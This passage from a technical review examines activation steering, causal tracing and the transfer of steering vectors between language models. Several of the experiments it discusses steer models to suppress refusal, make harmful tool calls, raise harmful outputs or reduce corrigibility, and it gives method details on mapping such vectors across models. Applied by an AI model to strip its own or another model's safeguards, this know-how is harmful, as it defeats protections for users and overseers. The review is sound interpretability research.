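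The first-order formula gives a possible reason for the late advantage. At the end of the model, apart from normalisation, the gradient is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two answers. If the steering vector points along this difference towards the chosen word, it affects the answer directly and needs no further layers. The logit lens measures something close to this alignment. However, Billa added each vector at its natural length, so larger doses at late layers could account for some of the advantage.

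This evidence limits the middle-layer explanation more than it refutes it. Billa found that a refusal vector worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. Later layers have to carry a decision about refusal or truthfulness through a whole answer, whereas the last layers can produce the single word "France" on their own.

### Harder steering near the output

*Look Before You Steer* studies refusal using sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, the researchers looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. They counted a feature as out of reach if no coefficient up to 20 did so.

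| Model | Layer | Fractional depth | Features out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 0.49 | 2 of 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 0.88 | 46 of 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 0.80 | 12 of 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 0.88 | 27 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.48 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 0.74 | 0 of 300 |

The researchers excluded layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, where steerability collapsed, from their main analysis. In Llama, every feature reached the threshold at both layers, and the average coefficient needed to reach it rose only from 6.1 to 6.7.

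The results for Gemma support the idea that too little computation remains near the output, but they could also have causes other than the uneven doses discussed earlier. The researchers chose a different set of features at each layer. Their keyword test missed 43 per cent of refusals and agreed less with an independent judge at high coefficients. Some features that couldn't raise refusal enough still lowered it when subtracted, so they did affect refusal. The experiment also included no early layers, so it can't show that steering works best in the middle layers.

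The study's main finding is that, within a layer, a feature needed a smaller coefficient if its direction was close to those of many other features, with a correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The neighbours of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal. Adding one such feature probably moves the activations along several refusal directions at once, which would give it a larger dot product with the gradient.

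### Does causal tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching, to choose which layers to edit when changing a stored fact with ROME. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where such an edit will succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME at each of nine layers to replace the correct answer with a false one. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

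The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit.

This is partly because ROME's success rate averaged over 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within those layers for tracing to explain. But the result also held for harder cases. Across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most consistently when the edit had to restore the right answer after noise had corrupted the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

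Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. Causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact while producing an answer, but that may not be the only or best place to change it. They still credit tracing with helping to identify the last subject token as a good position for ROME's edits.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the method of localisation matters. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that turn it into the required form of answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick out the later components, and editing those can change one kind of answer while leaving the fact available for another. Fine-tuning the lookup components made the change more robust. This study and that of Hase and colleagues could both be right, because edits at many layers can succeed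 on the original prompt yet differ in how well they remove the fact. Hase and colleagues also tested reworded prompts, with the same result, but rewording is a milder test than asking for the answer in another form.

### What each result allows one to conclude

An accurate probe shows that a property can be read from the activations on texts like those tested. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes two further tests. The first is whether the same probe still works, without retraining, when the experimenter changes the part of the input that the property depends on. The second is whether moving the activation along the probe's direction has the same effect on the model as changing that input. Only the second test shows that the model uses the information the probe detects.

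If replacing a layer's state changes the answer, that state carries a difference that matters to the answer, for that pair of prompts and that token position. The layer itself may not have produced the difference, because it could have come from earlier layers. The depth at which the effect starts to rise is more useful than its size at the last layer.

A steering peak is the layer where a particular vector changed the results of a particular test most, at the strengths tried. It doesn't show where the behaviour arises, because a vector can change the behaviour at layers that the model doesn't normally use for it.

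To claim that one layer both carries and controls sycophancy, an experimenter would need three results from the same model and questions. The layer should be among the first where a probe detects sycophancy in new wording, and patching there should change the answer. Steering there should also affect sycophancy more than adding random vectors or steering at neighbouring layers, all at equal strength.

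## Which parts of a steering intervention transfer to another model?

The method, vector, layer and steering strength from a successful steering experiment might each also work in another model. If an experimenter reuses all four and steering fails, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. Reusing only the method should be safest, because the experimenter then fits the other three to the new model.

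### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

Even the steering method doesn't always transfer to another model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues found this in *Steering off Course* (2025), where they tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a few models.

One of the three, DoLa, tries to improve factual answers without adding a vector. It uses the logit lens to decode predictions at earlier layers and picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each plausible next token by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

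```
score(token) = log( final probability / earlier probability )
```

Suppose the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and that of "Seattle" rises from 0.01 to 0.30. The model would normally choose "Paris", but DoLa chooses "Seattle" because its probability has grown by a factor of 30 rather than four.

The original DoLa results covered only the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues tested the method on ten models from seven families. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26 to 32 per cent in Llama 1 7B and from 23 to 26 per cent in Pythia 6.9B, but made no difference in five models and lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points in three, even with the best settings for each model. When they decoded the answers layer by layer, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low and then jumped at the same late layer, so DoLa's comparison of the final layer with an early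 one provided little information. OLMo 7B already showed this jump after 100 billion tokens of pretraining.

The other two methods replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A prompt might give "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then ask for the partner of "fast". For a function vector, the experimenter takes the attention heads that matter most to the task, averages each head's output over many such prompts, and adds the sum of these averages to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples. For a task vector, the experimenter copies the whole state at one layer from a prompt with examples and uses it to replace the state at that layer in a prompt without them.

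Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, such as finding opposites, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows how many model-task pairs passed a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
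| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Selection noise should push these figures up, because they use the best layer for each combination. The middle row also uses the best of eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads. In a 32-layer model, that means choosing from 2,048 settings scored on 50 word pairs.

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond to steering at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so choosing a slightly wrong layer could make them much less effective. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for naming capitals became effective only when it combined 128 attention heads, far more than the handful that the function-vector method assumes carry a task. It kept improving up to 512 heads, half the model's total.

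Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural cause by comparing the models' numbers of layers, attention heads and key-value heads, their widths, vocabularies, activation functions and context lengths, but found no pattern. The models also differed in training data, so this comparison couldn't rule architecture out. None of the three methods is CAA, so these results don't show how well CAA transfers to other models.

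### Why a strength doesn't carry over

A steering strength copied from another model is of little use without the relative dose, which corrects for the length of the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each number in the stream typically varies between texts of the same class. The standard deviation was about 0.1 in Llama 3.1 8B (a variance of about 0.01) and about 63 to 84 in Gemma 3 12B (a variance of 4,000 to 7,000). A vector long enough to overwhelm Llama could therefore have little effect on Gemma.

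The same relative dose may also have different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker scaled every steering vector to the norm of the residual stream, but used a reference strength of 0.1 for Llama and Qwen3.5 and 0.01 for Gemma. They attribute this difference to Gemma's much larger norm, but the scaling should already have corrected for that. Perhaps a few very large components account for most of Gemma's norm, so that a vector with a tenth of that norm is huge relative to the other components.

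In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered how often six models propose harmful tool calls, such as one that filters out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They measured steering strength in units of each layer's own activations. For each model, they chose the smallest strength that came close to the best effect without lowering accuracy on legitimate tool use by more than 5 percentage points. For making harmful calls more likely, this strength was 8 in both Qwen3.5 models, 4 in both Llama 3.1 models, and 1 and 2 in the two Ministral 3 models. It was roughly the same across sizes of one model but differed by up to eight times between families.

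The rule for choosing a steering strength, such as a limit on capability loss or a fixed side effect on neutral text, therefore transfers better between models than the strength itself.

### Why a vector needs a map

A steering vector from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, but the residual stream of Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584, so an experimenter can't add the vector to Qwen's residual stream. Equal widths wouldn't be enough, because separately trained models don't share axes. The same problem applies to the bias probes that Huang and colleagues moved between Llama and Qwen.

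An invented example with two numbers per state shows the problem. In model A, the first number represents agreement with the user and the second represents formality. In model B, the first represents formality and the second represents agreement, on twice the scale. The vector for agreement in A is (1, 0), and copying it into B makes B more formal. The matrix that converts A's states into B's is

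```
M = | 0  1 |
    | 2  0 |
```

and it turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), which is the right vector for B.

For real models, the experimenter has to estimate M. Both models read the same texts, and the experimenter records a state from one layer of each. The fit then minimises the squared error over all texts x:

```
minimise over M and b:   Σ ‖ M·h_A(x) + b − h_B(x) ‖²
steering vector for B:   v_B = M·v_A
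```

The offset b cancels in the second line because a steering vector is the difference between two states that both contain b.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares copied and mapped vectors in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Vectors can be copied between the two Llama models because they have the same width. Llama 2's own corrigibility vector raised its corrigibility score from 64 to 91 per cent, while the vector copied from Llama 3.1 lowered it to 56. Copying in the other direction lowered Llama 3.1's score from 82 to 48 per cent. With vectors mapped from the other model, both models scored about as well as with their own.

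### When a perfect match is built in

The success of those mapped vectors is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because Huang, Huang and colleagues fitted the map M on the same contrasting texts that produced the steering vectors. The sycophancy set has 2,000 texts (1,000 pairs), while each state in the three models has at least 3,584 numbers. With more numbers than texts, least squares can usually match every text exactly. M then converts each difference in model A into the corresponding difference in model B, and the average of the converted differences is B's own steering vector. If they used the full set, the experiment steered B with the same vector it would have had without any mapping.

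For sycophancy, a good match is also weak evidence of transfer, because each model's own vector raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

A better test is to fit the map on texts about one behaviour and use it to transfer the vector for another. The next table shows the percentage of harmful outputs under both procedures. Each pair of figures is in the same order as the source models in the second column.

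| Receiving model | Source models | Unsteered | Own vector | Map from the same behaviour | Map from another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Qwen2, Llama 3.1 | 0 | 96 | 96, 96 | 94, 36 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 | 0 | 88 | 90, 88 | 42, 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2, Qwen2 | 4 | 100 | 96, 98 | 38, 64 |

With maps from another behaviour, most vectors lost more than half of their effect, but what remained was substantial in every case. This remaining effect is better evidence of something shared between the models than the near-perfect scores in the previous column. Both Llama models responded more to a vector from Qwen2 than to one from the other Llama, so being in the same family gave no advantage here.

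### Maps fitted on neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker kept the texts about truthfulness and sentiment out of the fit. They used 12,800 neutral texts to link Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B in all six directions. They also carried probes, which need a different formula because a probe has to read the receiving model's states. If N is the matrix fitted in the reverse direction, from B to A, then

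```
probe for B:   w_B = Nᵀ·w_A
```

This gives the score that A's probe would give after N had converted B's state back into A's coordinates.

The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, less than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Probe accuracy has a ceiling, so the two scales aren't quite equivalent. When accuracy was converted to d′, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and still did better than the vectors in nine comparisons. But nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

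Some of the steering effect may be lost because the maps are imperfect, so better maps might transfer more of it. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in the receiving model's states on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Steering vectors should be easier to transfer between models from one family, because those models share a tokeniser and much of their training text. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) mapped a vector that suppresses refusal from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. They report that it had the same effect as the larger model's own vector, based on about 15 answers at each steering strength. Their published formula adds an offset b to the mapped vector, and this addition would be the same for every vector, whatever behaviour it targets. If the experiments followed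 that formula, some of the effect could have come from the offset.

Bello and colleagues also describe a study from the same period in which Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with maps of this kind. Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear map, which they trained on the same data as the steering vectors.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took vectors that make a model answer in another language and transferred them between the same two Gemma models. The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the larger model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few in between, so an average over all languages would describe neither group. They also tested the map by running text through the small model's early layers and finishing in the large model. The error in predicting the next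 token was 39 per cent higher than with the large model alone.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map between models on their token embeddings instead of their middle layers. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3, converted with that map, could steer the 8B version. This suggests that some of the correspondence between model sizes holds throughout the residual stream.

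### How transfer studies pair their layers

A map links one layer in the source to one in the receiver, so the experimenter must choose both. The studies did this in different ways:

| Study | Source → receiver | Layers | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all directions | 14, 14 and 21 | Same relative depth, about 0.44 |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B → 9B | – | Sweep in both models |
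| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 19 → 32 | Most closely correlated activations |
| Bonás and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | 18 → 40 | Best probe in each model |
| Bonás and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 21 → 20 | Best probe in each model |
| Bonás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 26 → 78 | Best probe in each model |

All four approaches need some access to the receiving model, if only to fit the map. None tests whether the source model's best steering layer predicts the receiver's. Chen and colleagues' method finds layers that hold similar information, but those layers may not respond similarly to steering. Choosing layers by relative depth assumes that the best layer sits at the same relative depth in both models, and copying layer choices from Llama 3.1 to Qwen2.5 showed how wrong that assumption can be.

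Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that the layer with the best probe may not be the best one for steering. The layers they used in the three larger models are at fractional depths of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.99. The last of these, layer 78 of the 70B model, is the second-to-last layer, so steering there can affect the computation of only one later layer. The next table shows how much steering raised the rate of harmful tool calls, in percentage points.

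| Receiving model | Carried vector | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

In Qwen3.5 27B, the transferred vector did far better than the model's own. Transferring a vector from a smaller model that makes more harmful calls could be most useful for well-behaved models, which provide few examples of such calls from which to build one. The Llama comparison is less fair because the transferred vector was applied at a strength of 4 and the model's own at 8.

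The controls were also less favourable for Llama. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in the three larger models, but a direction built with shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B, more than the transferred vector did. Much of the effect in that model may not depend on which calls were labelled harmful.

### Sibling models with the same architecture

Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both are built from the same base model, so any difference between them must come from later training or from how the experiment treats them. The test has 470 questions on 11 kinds of cognitive bias, including framing effects and base-rate neglect. Liu and Sreedhar count how often a model gives the answer the bias makes tempting.

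In one study, researchers steered models on the three kinds of bias to which they were most vulnerable, adding a direction from a linear probe at a fixed strength α throughout the answer. In the instruction-tuned model, the rate of biased answers rose steadily from 31 per cent at α = 5 to 69 per cent at α = −5, and every answer stayed coherent. In the reasoning model, the same protocol had no steady effect at any of the four layers tested. At layer 31, the rate fluctuated within a range of 5 percentage points. A probe could still detect the bias in that model, so a lack of readable information doesn't explain the failure.

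The architecture can't explain it either, but uneven steering strength might, especially at layer 31, the last of the 32. The reasoning model also writes much more before it answers, so it has more chances to correct the effects of steering. Liu and Sreedhar therefore don't rule out that a calibrated strength, or steering at several layers, would work. Cui and Chen tuned the layer and strength for each model and improved the same reasoning model's answers on several tests.

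Because the reasoning model and the instruction-tuned model come from the same weights, their axes should still roughly correspond. An experimenter could therefore swap their steering vectors without a map between the two activation spaces, which separately trained models don't allow. If the reasoning model's vector steered the instruction-tuned model but not the reasoning model itself, the vector would be valid and the difference would lie in how the two models' later layers respond to it.

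Reasoning training can also remove the behaviour that the experimenter wants to steer. In the 32B version of OLMo 3, the instruction-tuned model gave biased answers to 19.6 per cent of the questions and the reasoning model to 0.4 per cent. A vector that reduces bias has almost no room to work in the second model. (Liu and Sreedhar caution that fewer biased answers doesn't mean more correct ones, since a model can also be wrong in other ways.)

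A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so copying a vector between them is more likely to work than copying one between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which vectors, such as one for power-seeking, transferred between models of the same architectural family. Chat training may still affect steering methods differently. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse.

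The best layer for steering may or may not stay the same in another model. In the sycophancy experiments of Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, the chosen layer was the same for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, but differed by one step of the five-layer search for those of Llama 3.0.

### What to measure again, and what a transfer claim should report

An experimenter can reuse the contrasting texts, the test questions and the search procedure on a new model. Rebuilding the vector takes little work, since CAA needs only a few hundred pairs of texts. Fitting a map between the two models takes more, because Sadeghi and Becker ran thousands of texts through both models and Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens. Transferring the old vector is therefore worthwhile mainly when the new model produces too few examples of the behaviour. With either method, the layer, the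 strength and the damage to other abilities need to be measured again.

A claim that steering transferred should give the layer in both models and how the experimenter chose it, along with the relative dose. It should also name the test and give the unsteered score, which shows how much room there was for a change. The comparison should be with the receiving model's own vector at its own best layer. Most transfer studies use the model's own vector at the same layer as the carried one, which leaves out any loss from a poor choice of layer. The full share has two parts:

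```
share kept =   ( carried vector at chosen layer / own vector at chosen layer )
             × ( own vector at chosen layer / own vector at best layer )
```

In Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep, Llama's own truthfulness vector had an effect of 0.33 at layer 14, where they tested transfer, and 0.46 at layer 10. Its effect at layer 14 was therefore 72 per cent of its effect at layer 10. A vector from another model that was 70 per cent as effective as Llama's own at layer 14 would have only about 50 per cent of the effect that Llama's own vector had at layer 10.

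The carried vector also needs controls in the receiving model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between models on one set of concepts and tests it on others. It compares the carried vector with the receiver's own vector, a random direction and a map fitted on mismatched pairs. The mismatched pairs would show whether a map's output steers the model regardless of the input vector. When a language model scores the answers, using more than one is worthwhile, because the estimated fall in harmful calls in Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

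Any loss of capability belongs in the same sentence as the effect, measured at the same steering strength. With invented numbers, a complete claim might be that a sycophancy vector from Llama 3.1 8B, applied at layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B at a relative dose of 0.15, lowered the free-text sycophancy score from 2.3 to 1.7 and the MMLU score by 1.5 points. The claim would add that this was 75 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy from Qwen's own vector at its best layer, and that random vectors of equal length lowered the sycophancy score by less than 0.1.
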